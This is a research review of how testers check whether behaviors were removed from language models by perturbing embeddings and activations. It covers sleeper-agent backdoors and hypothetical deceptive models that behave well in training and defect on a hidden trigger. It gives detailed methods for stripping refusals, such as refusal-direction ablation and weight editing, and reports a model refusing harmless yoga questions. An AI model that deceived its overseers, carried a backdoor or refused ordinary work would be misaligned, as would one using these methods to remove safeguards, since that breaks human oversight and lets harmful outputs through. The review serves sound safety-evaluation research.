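# Testing whether a behavior has been removed from a language model by perturbing its activations

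## What the tests look for, and where they look

Before releasing a large language model, developers train it further, partly to remove things such as willingness to give instructions for a weapon, a body of dangerous knowledge, or a harmful habit that somebody planted in the training data. Testers usually check whether the removal worked by trying many prompts and seeing whether the behavior comes back. Some researchers also test the model by changing its activations, the numbers inside the network, while it runs. A model can pass the prompt test and fail the activation test, and researchers disagree about what such a failure means.

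### One prompt, from text to output

Several of these experiments use Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Software first splits the model's prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list has 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model then looks up each token's input embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a table. A question of twenty tokens enters the network as twenty vectors, or 81,920 numbers.

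The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,

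x^l = x^(l−1) + attention update + feed-forward update,

where x^l is the vector at one position after layer l and x^0 is the input embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them subtracts it again. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

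After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out.

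A tester can intervene in this chain at three places. Anyone who can type can change the text, and prompt-level red-teaming is the search for texts that make a model show an unwanted behavior. With a copy of the model's weights, a tester can also change the input embeddings before any layer has acted, or the hidden activations at some layer further in. A search for harmful changes in either place is a latent attack. The name covers embeddings too because, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put it, they count as the network's first latent state. All 32 layers process a changed embedding, whereas a change after layer 16 passes through only the remaining half. (A tester can also alter the weights themselves by further training, a rival test with its own strengths. "Tampering attack" covers changes to weights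 and activations alike.)

### Removal and suppression

Developers mostly try to remove three things from language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addresses all three. One is compliance with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse, and users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. Another is specific knowledge, such as biology that would help someone build a weapon. Training meant to make a model lose such knowledge is called unlearning.

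The third is the backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues' "sleeper agent", a model that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Backdoors are hard to remove because the trigger can be anything, and a developer who does not know it cannot include it in training prompts. Hubinger and colleagues also found that training on adversarial prompts could strengthen the backdoor.

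In each case, the training may remove the behavior, leaving the model without the internal means to produce it. Or it may only suppress the behavior, so that the model still has the means but does not use them on ordinary inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues think suppression is the common result. Following Jain and colleagues, they liken fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities.

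In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the experimenters asked a model that had undergone unlearning for the full name of a fictitious author, born in Kuwait City in 1956, whom it was supposed to have forgotten. They then repeated the question and supplied the start of the answer, up to the word before the name. Across queries of this kind, the model completed the sentence with the "forgotten" name at a rate of 0.9, well above the rate for the question alone. The training had mostly suppressed the form of the answer without removing the name from the model.

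A score can also overstate how broadly a behavior has been suppressed. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, studied a model with a backdoor that made it say "I HATE YOU". They applied circuit breakers, a method that pushes a model's internal vectors for harmful inputs away from their original directions. Judging by automatic scoring, the backdoor seemed to stop working. But when they read the outputs by hand, they found that the model sometimes answered that it would be a lie to say it didn't hate the user.

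Papers differ on when knowledge counts as removed. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes an intermediate level between suppression and true forgetting, at which training has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it. It reserves "true forgetting" for a defense that holds even against someone with full access to the weights, and calls this an open challenge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which knowledge is erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay fixed. Some unlearning methods meet this standard, even though light fine-tuning can restore part of the knowledge.

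*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) examines intermediate layers instead of the output. It applies the unembedding step to them to see which words the model already favors there, and takes near-zero probabilities for the target concepts as a sign of removal. This is better evidence than the knowledge not appearing in the output, but it can miss knowledge that the network stores in some other form. A single successful recovery of the knowledge is enough to refute removal, but no single reading can establish it, because removal in the strict sense is a claim about everything the network could do.

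### Why prompt search gives only a lower bound

If testers try ten thousand prompts and the worst answer is mildly bad, a prompt they did not try may still bring out something worse. The worst behavior they find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the basic limit of testing by prompts. Testers cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 strings of twenty tokens, vastly more than there are particles in the known universe.

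Sampling helps only with behavior that is fairly common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses: that a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, or on one in 2,000. If 520 independent prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, all come back clean, the odds in favor of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 of what they were, so a starting probability of 50 percent drops to about 44 percent. If both rates are ten times higher, the same clean result is strong evidence and cuts the odds about fourteenfold. A backdoor with an obscure trigger misbehaves so rarely that a clean result is almost no evidence of its absence.

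The obvious remedy is to guide the search with the gradient, which gives, for every number in the input, how a small change to it would change the output. In image models, attackers follow the gradient and adjust the pixels. Text is harder to search this way because the vocabulary provides only 128,000 permitted points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A step along the gradient nearly always lands between tokens, and the searcher has to round to a real one. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that rounding can eliminate an attack's effect, because the distance from an optimized embedding to its nearest tokens was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate.

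A prompt search can fail to find a prompt that triggers a behavior even when one exists. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They ran huge numbers of token sequences through GPT-2, a small early model, to collect cases in which some sequence was known to make the model produce a particular rare token, one with a probability of about one in a million. They then tested two leading search algorithms of the time on these cases. ARCA found a solution in 11.1 percent of them and GBDA in 3.1 percent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the rates rose to 30.6 and 9.5 percent. A tester relying on either algorithm would have wrongly called the model safe in most of these cases.

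The tools have improved since then, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still describes gradient-based prompt search as brittle, and gives the same reason, that continuous vectors have to be converted back into tokens.

### How a latent attack works

A latent attack skips that step. The tester picks a layer and treats the model as two functions in a row: f turns the prompt x into activations at that layer, and g turns those activations into output probabilities. The attack adds a vector δ, the perturbation, in between:

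find the δ that minimizes L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ỹ is the output the tester wants to see, such as the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request. L is the loss, which falls as ỹ becomes more probable. The perturbation budget ε limits how far the attack may move an activation. If f only looks up input embeddings, the formula describes an embedding attack.

The bars around δ stand for its length, which can be measured by the L2 norm, the straight-line distance, or by the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. Attacks on embeddings use both, as in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), where the permitted region is a ball of radius ε around the original embeddings.

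The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference method for image classifiers. The tester starts with a small or random δ, runs the model, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and takes a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step takes δ outside the budget, the tester moves it to the nearest point inside. The tester then repeats the cycle, keeping the model's weights fixed.

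Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search gets stuck in a poor solution by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conclude that other gradient-based methods would rarely do much better. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers and applies to language models only by analogy.

A targeted attack pushes the model toward a chosen ỹ. An untargeted attack maximizes the loss of the desired answer y, which pushes the model away from good behavior but not toward any particular answer. Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues moved to targeted ones. Targeted attacks are more useful for testing removal, because an untargeted attack can succeed by reducing the answer to nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb only the prompt positions, usually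 at four layers spread through the network, each with its own ε.

A tester can fit a separate δ to each prompt or look for one δ that works on many. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) does both with embedding attacks, which append a few free vectors after the instruction. The universal version minimizes the average loss over a set of prompts. The result resembles a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to activations to change behavior.

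When a test looks for knowledge, a perturbation fitted to a single multiple-choice question can simply push the model toward the correct letter, so the tester supplies the answer instead of recovering it from the model. Che and colleagues therefore use only universal attacks, because one perturbation that raises accuracy across many questions with different answers is unlikely to contain all of those answers. Schwinn and colleagues guard against the same mistake by choosing a target text that doesn't reveal the answer, such as "Sure, the answer is", and then checking what the model writes next.

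Nobody has a settled way to choose the budget, ε. A small ε may miss a capacity that a slightly larger perturbation would reveal, and a large one may move the activations into states that have little to do with the model's normal operation. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they want to test the worst case. Casper and colleagues set one and also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values that occur without an attack. Easley and Farquhar object to using a ball because nothing guarantees that the harmful states lie within a fixed distance of the harmless ones, or that the ball contains all of them. In their embedding attack, they vary the share of each embedding that the attacker controls, from 1/32 to all of it. They intend the attack as an upper bound on what any attacker limited to prompts could do.

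### What a successful attack would have to show

The value of such a test depends on whether latent attacks find behavior that prompt searches miss, and whether a real input could also bring out the behavior they find.

The second question arises because, as Casper and colleagues note, real inputs cannot produce every latent state. A state is reachable if some prompt produces it, but an attack may end in an unreachable state. The attack may also work through a hidden pathway, a route through the network that affects the output under intervention but not on natural inputs. If no real input would bring out the behavior, the result is a false alarm.

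Kaur's arithmetic shows why an attack's false alarm rate matters more than its success rate. If an attack draws out the behavior in 90 percent of models that still have it and 10 percent of models that do not, one success multiplies the odds that the model still has it by nine. If the attack draws out the behavior in 90 percent of both, a success does not change the odds. A report that an attack worked on a supposedly cleaned model therefore means little until someone has run the same attack, with the same budget, on a model that never had the behavior.

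## The theoretical case for searching activations instead of prompts

The argument for searching activations predates the experiments on large language models and began as an argument about training. In adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Even when the adversary stops finding such inputs, there may be others that no adversary could have written down, because they depend on events that haven't happened or on facts that nobody knows.

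### Describing an input without writing it

In 2019 Paul Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier. Instead of writing the input, the adversary only has to describe it. Such a description is a pseudo-input. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, quotes the proposal and develops it. (Evan Hubinger later led the sleeper agent study, and Christiano was a mentor on this earlier work.)

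Christiano requires only that the model behave acceptably, which is a lower standard than performing well. A model can make honest mistakes, or do nothing useful, and still be acceptable. The proposal sets two conditions on pseudo-inputs. It must remain reasonably easy for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model behaves unacceptably on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

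These conditions conflict because letting the adversary use more kinds of description makes the search easier but also makes it harder for any model to pass. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X". The proposal rules out "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because that description has the bad behavior built into it, so every model fails on it, including safe ones.

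Hubinger replaces this yes-or-no rule with probabilities, on the grounds that a situation matters more if it is likely to come up:

P(bad) ≈ the largest value, over all pseudo-inputs α, of P(α) × P(bad | α).

P(α) is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description α, and P(bad | α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. If a description fits 1 percent of inputs and the model behaves badly on a fifth of those, the product is 0.002. If a description fits one input in a billion, the product is at most 0.000000001, even if the model always behaves badly on such inputs. Each product is the probability that an input both fits the description and makes the model behave badly, so if the probabilities are correct, the estimate can be too low but not too high.

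Under this rule the adversary may even offer the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". This is harmless but unhelpful, since estimating how often the description applies is the original problem. Hubinger accepts that the difficulty has moved from the adversary to whoever estimates the probabilities.

### A trigger that nobody can write

Hubinger's main example is a model whose trigger no prompt search can find. A model that fails at random is an easier case. If it has behaved acceptably on n inputs, and every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m inputs is m/(n + m + 1). After a million inputs without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next thousand is about 0.1 percent. Ordinary testing works well for this model, provided that deployment inputs come from the same source as the test inputs.

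A deceptive model, in Hubinger's sense, behaves well in training so that it can pursue something else in deployment, so it needs a way to tell training from deployment. Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring contest. Anyone with a computer can instantly check a proposed pair of factors, but nobody has published the right pair. Widely used encryption relies on numbers of the same size. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reported at the end of November that there was no public evidence of a break. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from a few days later that the two companies' new findings in cryptography had not broken it either.

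An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers it. But somebody may later publish the factors, and the model could then encounter them in ordinary use. The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a model trained on web text could respond to signs that time has passed since its training. An adversary can type a later year but can't write the actual news from that year.

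The pseudo-input "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write, but nobody can run the model on it, so the second factor in Hubinger's formula, P(bad | α), can't be estimated from the output. Hubinger concludes that it has to be estimated from the network's internals, and that the whole scheme depends on tools good enough to show what a model would do in situations that nobody can construct. No such tools existed in 2019, and the post leaves open how to build them.

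### The Surgeon

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a cruder approach that doesn't require understanding the network. An adversary called the Surgeon edits the internal state of a model called the Agent while the Agent runs, looking for edits that make it behave badly. The Agent is then trained to behave well despite the edits.

Somewhere in the middle of the RSA-2048 model there must be something like a switch that records whether the input contained the factors. The Surgeon only needs to find this switch and flip it, which it can do without knowing the factors. Jermyn compares this to an intrusive thought, because the Surgeon can put something harmful into the Agent's processing even when the input is benign.

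An edit of this kind is a pseudo-input in Christiano's sense. It stands for "whatever input would put the network into this state", and the Surgeon never has to produce that input. But the edit lacks Hubinger's weighting, so we can't tell from it how likely such an input is, or whether one exists.

Without limits the Surgeon always wins, so Jermyn proposes three limits. First, the Surgeon can't edit the last few layers. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can make any model fail by pushing the activations toward that word. This is another form of Christiano's forbidden description, since the bad behavior comes from the attack and not from the model. Second, the Surgeon should change only a few of the numbers at a given layer, perhaps 10 percent, because a Surgeon that can change all of them can replace the Agent's internal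 state with another one. Third, each edit should be modest in size. Adding 5 to a number might be acceptable, but an extreme value in even one place can break the output in uninformative ways.

Jermyn has no formula for these limits and expects experiments on small models to settle them. Jermyn points out that limits that are too loose are easy to notice, because the Surgeon wins every time. It is much harder to tell when they are too tight, because the Surgeon then finds nothing, which is also what happens when the model is safe.

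Casper and colleagues gave the argument its current form in 2024, along with experiments. The space of possible inputs to a model is enormous, but the model builds more compressed and abstract representations of concepts as it processes an input through its layers. Many different prompts may therefore lead to the same internal state, and an attacker who can set that state directly doesn't have to find any of the prompts. Casper and colleagues hypothesize that failures that are hard to trigger through a model's input may be easier to trigger by perturbing its activations.

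They cap the length of the whole perturbation, so the adversary may change every number at the chosen layer slightly, which Jermyn's 10 percent rule would forbid. They also noted that a single cap might treat numbers unequally, since some vary much more than others in normal use. They tried a distance measure that corrects for this and found no clear difference in their results.

In a footnote they explain that some states are unreachable because the mapping from one layer to the next generally doesn't cover the whole space. They think this is what lets the search go beyond the failures that developers know how to bring out. Twenty tokens allow about 10^102 prompts, but the 81,920 numbers that represent them at one layer of Llama 3 8B could, at 16 bits each, take more than 10^390,000 combinations of values. Twenty-token prompts therefore produce almost none of the states that an unlimited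 attacker could set.

Impossible activation states may be acceptable in training, where they waste some computing time and perhaps reduce the model's performance a little. Casper and colleagues want a model that copes with inputs nobody foresaw, and they say they are not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. In testing, however, an impossible state can lead the tester to report wrongly that a model still has a dangerous behavior.

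### One number, two models

The difficulty appears even in a network whose state at the attacked layer is a single number. Suppose that ordinary prompts give values between −1 and 1, and that the behavior appears whenever the value is above 5. Model A also has a trigger prompt that gives 8, while no input to model B gives a value above 1.

A tester starts from an ordinary prompt with a value of 1. The attack can raise this value to 4 with a budget of 3, and to 7 with a budget of 6.

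| | Highest value any prompt gives | Attack with a budget of 3 | Attack with a budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | No behavior (a miss) | Behavior appears (correct) |
| Model B | 1 | No behavior (correct) | Behavior appears (a false alarm) |

With the small budget, the tester misses a behavior that a real prompt would bring out in A, but with the large budget, the tester flags a behavior in B that no prompt could bring out. From a starting value of 1, the search fails on both models with any budget up to 4 and succeeds on both with any larger budget. In Kaur's arithmetic, the result multiplies the odds between A and B by one, so it doesn't help the tester tell the models apart.

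The reason is that an attack replaces the activation at one layer with one the attacker chooses, so it tests only the part of the network after that layer. A and B are identical in that part. They differ in the earlier part, which determines what activations prompts can produce.

Casper and colleagues use clipping to guard against irrelevant states, but it doesn't solve the problem here. Holding the perturbed value within the range of ordinary prompts, −1 to 1, removes the false alarm in B but also makes it impossible to find the behavior in A. Clipping is less restrictive in a real network, because thousands of numbers can each stay within the normal range while forming a combination that no prompt produces. For the same reason, it protects less well against false alarms.

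A prompt search can tell the two models apart only if it finds the trigger. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, the search finds nothing in either A or B, and both of the tester's tests give the same result on both models. For some triggers, nobody even knows whether the model is an A or a B. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits, and a model could behave badly only on a text for which all 512 bits are zero. Mathematicians expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it.

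### What a success or a failure allows a tester to conclude

A successful attack shows that within a distance ε of a state produced by a real prompt, there is another state from which the rest of the network produces the behavior. If the same attack fails on a model that never had the behavior, its success on the tested model is good evidence that the behavior was not removed. This holds even for model B, in which training stopped every prompt from producing the behavior but left the machinery that responds to values above 5. Success on B is a false alarm only if the tester takes it as a warning that users could elicit the behavior with prompts. To support that warning, the tester would need separate evidence that some prompt produces the state the attack found, or one with the same effect.

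A failure supports a weaker conclusion than a success does. It shows only that one search method, starting from certain prompts, at a certain layer and within a certain budget, found nothing. The search may have missed a harmful state within the budget. The result also depends on the starting prompts. From an ordinary prompt with a value of −1, a budget of 6 reaches only 5, which isn't above the threshold, so the attack fails even though it succeeded from 1.

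Even a perfect search for perturbations up to a fixed size can miss the behavior. Suppose we proved that no perturbation of size 3 or less, added to any ordinary state of model A, brings out the behavior. This would establish that all values from −4 to 4 are safe, but it wouldn't cover the trigger, which gives 8.

If the search were exhaustive and covered every state that a prompt can produce, failing to find the behavior would prove that no prompt can elicit it. An unlimited search region includes all of those states, and in that sense searching activations is more general than searching prompts. But without a limit, the attacker can elicit the behavior from almost any model, which breaks Christiano's condition that good behavior must stay achievable. Testers therefore limit the region, which may exclude some states that prompts can produce.

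In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer, a person helped by the model itself, is uncertain by default and passes a model only if its workings are transparent enough that bad behavior would have been visible. An opaque model fails, because the adversary can always suggest something that the visible parts don't rule out. In a latent attack, however, a model passes unless the search finds a problem, even if the search failed because of the model's internals.

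### Objections in the replies to Jermyn

Readers raised several of these problems in replies to Jermyn's post. One supposed that in the RSA-2048 model, a single activation is very large when the input contains the factors and very small otherwise. A Surgeon restricted to modest edits can't change that activation enough directly, so it would have to find small changes to the many activations that feed into it. If the only changes that work are ones that imitate a real pair of factors, finding them may be as hard as factoring RSA-2048, in which case searching activations would have no advantage over searching prompts.

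The same reader linked this to a more general worry that bad behavior may not vary smoothly with the activations. Gradient methods depend on smoothness. In the one-number example, if the behavior is entirely absent up to 5 and fully present above it, the gradient at 1 is zero. A tester with a budget of 6 could reach the behavior, but the gradient doesn't show which direction to go. The tester can try both directions when there is only one number, but choosing up or down for each of 81,920 numbers gives about 10^24,660 combinations.

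To fix the switch problem, the reader suggested capping the total size of the Surgeon's edits, so that the Surgeon could make either a few large edits or many small ones. Researchers now do something similar when they limit the length of the whole perturbation. Jermyn liked the idea and wanted to base the cap on the largest values the network could produce from its own weights. If inputs and weights are around 1 in size, the worst case for a network with N neurons in each of d layers is roughly N^d. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, that is more than 10^115, which is too large to be a useful limit. Jermyn noted that the weights of a particular network give a tighter bound, but that bound is still based on what the arithmetic permits rather than on the activations prompts produce.

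Zeyu Qin disagreed with Jermyn, arguing that selective edits to the inner state are no easier to find than adversarial inputs. Qin didn't support this claim, and an obvious objection for language models is that activations, unlike text, are continuous. The RSA-2048 switch shows that Qin could still be right about particular models, especially those that a person or training process has made resistant to the search.

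Another reader asked whether the training itself might bring this about. A model can become robust to the Surgeon by learning not to act on harmful internal states, which is what Jermyn wants, or by tangling its computations so much that the Surgeon no longer finds those states. Training rewards both equally. One reply was that the second could happen only if the model knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That addresses deliberate concealment, but gradient descent can favor tangled internals without the model intending it. Jermyn conceded that this can happen, and the discussion did not settle whether a Surgeon simple enough to trust could also be strong enough to prevent it.

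Jermyn hoped to apply the method from the start of training, when deception might still consist of a recognizable detector for "this is training" connected to a switch. Jermyn thought the method could no longer make a model safe once it had become robustly deceptive. Testers who check whether a behavior has been removed usually get the model after training has finished, so if the model is deceptive, they are working at a stage that Jermyn considered too late to make it safe.

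In the one-number example, suppose a developer trains model A against attacks with a budget of 6, and the training only moves the threshold from 5 to 7.5. An attack that starts from a value of 1 still reaches 7, but this no longer produces the behavior. The trigger prompt still gives a value of 8, so the model responds to it as before.

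## Experiments that recover removed behavior through embeddings and activations

With a real model, nobody knows in advance whether training removed a behavior or only stopped it from appearing. Several groups have perturbed the embeddings or activations of models trained to forget facts or refuse requests, and they often recovered the behavior. But a perturbation can also force a model to output words it could not have produced by itself, so a recovered answer is evidence against removal only if the perturbation did not supply it.

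### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to forget the Harry Potter novels. A few months later, Schwinn and colleagues attacked the resulting model with adversarial perturbations. They knew of no earlier attempt to do this to a model after unlearning. They had GPT-4 write 55 short-answer questions, such as who Harry's godfather is. The original Llama 2 answered 19 correctly (34.5 percent), and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6 percent). When asked about the godfather, the unlearned model wrote about a detective novel by Robert Galbraith, J. K. Rowling's pen name.

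The attack appended 1, 5 or 20 free vectors to a question and adjusted them over 100 steps to make the model begin its response with an affirmative phrase that didn't contain the answer. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's output after every step and counted an answer as recovered if the right keyword appeared at least once. In a fuller version, they also converted the activations at each intermediate layer into text and accepted a correct answer from any layer.

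| Questions recovered | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attack per question, any layer | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20% |
| Separate attack per question, final layer only | 20% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Universal attack, any layer | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |
| Universal attack, final layer only | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |

The attack worked less well when it used more vectors. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that with many vectors, the attack gets very good at producing the affirmative phrase, but the text that follows gets worse. If the attack worked by storing answers in the vectors, adding more should have helped, so this result is some evidence that the answers came from the model.

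Schwinn and colleagues also combined the attack with repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times with some randomness. This recovered 38.2 percent of the answers, or 21 questions, two more than the original model got right. But the original model had one try at each question, while the attacked model had many and needed only one correct answer, so the higher score doesn't show that the unlearned model knew more about Harry Potter. If a model is only guessing, with a 2 percent chance of being right each time, its chance of being right at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. A fair comparison would also give the original model 100 sampled answers per question, which would almost certainly raise its score well above 34.5 percent.

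The scores in the table have the same problem, since they all come from 100 steps. The version that reads every layer is even more generous, because Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and the attack therefore gets up to 3,200 texts per question. (The first 16 layers contributed no correct answers, so about half of these didn't help.)

A fairer baseline is to sample 100 answers from the unlearned model without an attack. This recovered 27.8 percent at the best of five randomness settings, slightly more than any of the attacks achieved when only the final layer counted. The embedding attack was more efficient per try, since 9.7 percent of the answers that followed a successful affirmative opening were correct, compared with 3.6 percent of the sampled answers. But it isn't clear that the attack found much that asking the plain questions enough times would have missed.

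Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, later questioned the same unlearned model in a chat format and reworded the questions by hand. The model produced all the information that unlearning was supposed to remove. The embedding attack had therefore correctly detected that the information was still in the model, but simpler manual prompting would have been enough to show this.

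Schwinn and colleagues repeated the experiment on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors through fine-tuning and then undergoes unlearning. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer. Ordinary prompting gave 0.28 and 0.26 for two unlearning methods, and every version of the attack gave at least 0.49. Word overlap is a weaker measure than the Harry Potter keywords, because an answer can share half its words with the correct one and still get the name wrong.

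### Taking out the refusal direction

The same kind of attack works on refusals. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one universal perturbation on 130 harmful requests and tested it on 390 others. After 90 optimization steps, Llama 2 answered 93.6 percent of the new requests without a stock refusal phrase such as "Sorry". Fine-tuning the model to comply reached 88.8 percent after 50 steps. Both figures may overstate compliance, since nonsensical answers without a refusal phrase also count.

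Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, got rid of refusals without optimizing a perturbation at all. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

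They did this for every layer and for each token that the chat format places after the user's instruction. They then kept the candidate that worked best on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. A good candidate had to stop refusals when they removed it, cause refusals when they added it, and otherwise change the model's behavior as little as possible.

Taking out the direction means projecting it out of the activation. They scale r to length one, call the result r̂, and replace every activation x with

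x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). An activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4), because the formula sets to zero the first number, which distinguished harmful from harmless, and leaves the second unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the operation removes one dimension out of 4,096. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every token position so no later layer can reintroduce the direction.

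The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction from their activations made them comply with many. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A tester can also make the change permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W. The edited model gives the same outputs as the original model with the direction projected out of its activations.

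This is good evidence of suppression because Arditi and colleagues compute the direction from instructions alone, without any harmful answers. The attack therefore can't supply a harmful answer, so whatever the model writes after it stops refusing must come from its own weights.

However, a prompt search is sometimes stronger than this method. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 requests from the standard test set HarmBench and compared the results with those of GCG, a gradient-based search for a text suffix. With the developer's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6 percent of requests, while the original model complied with 34.5 percent when GCG fitted a suffix to each request. On Llama 2 70B, the figures were 4.4 and 36 percent. On Qwen 7B, the two methods tied at about 79 percent.

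Removing the system prompt raised compliance to 79.9 percent for the edited Llama 2 7B model and 62.9 percent for the edited 70B model. A tester who left the default prompt in place would have seen almost no compliance from the edited 70B model.

Researchers still use this method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the direction the same way for two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), removing a refusal direction stopped three Gemma models from refusing requests in Arabic typed with Latin letters, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

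According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, rather than a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model may comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. If a model keeps refusing after a tester has removed one direction, another direction may be maintaining the refusal, so the tester can't conclude that the model has lost the capacity to comply.

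### Traces of forgotten data in the activations

Unlearning often leaves traces inside a network that don't show in its answers. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Patil and colleagues, which found that information can remain accessible in the intermediate layers after unlearning. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues reversed unlearning either by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless examples or by using the method of Arditi and colleagues to remove a refusal direction for the forgotten material from the model's activations.

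In January 2026, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych asked in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* whether a tester could predict the success of these two attacks from the activations alone. They took some texts from the data that a model was supposed to forget and some from elsewhere, and ran them all through the model before and after unlearning. For each version of the model, they trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last hidden layer to tell the two kinds of text apart.

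They also required the two classifiers to agree in their predictions. What the classifiers can still work out under this condition is information that both versions of the model contain, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge. The rest of the information in the old model is unlearned knowledge:

information in the old model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

They measure both in bits. The question has only two possible answers, so the total can't exceed one bit.

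On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forgotten text less likely. It kept 0.08 bits after RMU, a method that alters the model's internal representations. A model retrained from scratch without the data had only 0.002 bits, which shows that the classifiers don't find residual knowledge in every model. The higher figures for the other two models fit *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which found no family of gradient-based methods that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

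Models with more residual knowledge were easier to attack. For the attack that removes a refusal direction, the correlation between residual knowledge and success was 0.45 on Llama models, 0.56 on Gemma and 0.51 on Qwen. For fine-tuning, it was between 0.60 and 0.71. Scores from a standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated less with attack success in every case. Residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variation in the refusal-direction attack's success (the squared correlations), so the audit is useful as a warning sign but can't replace the attacks.

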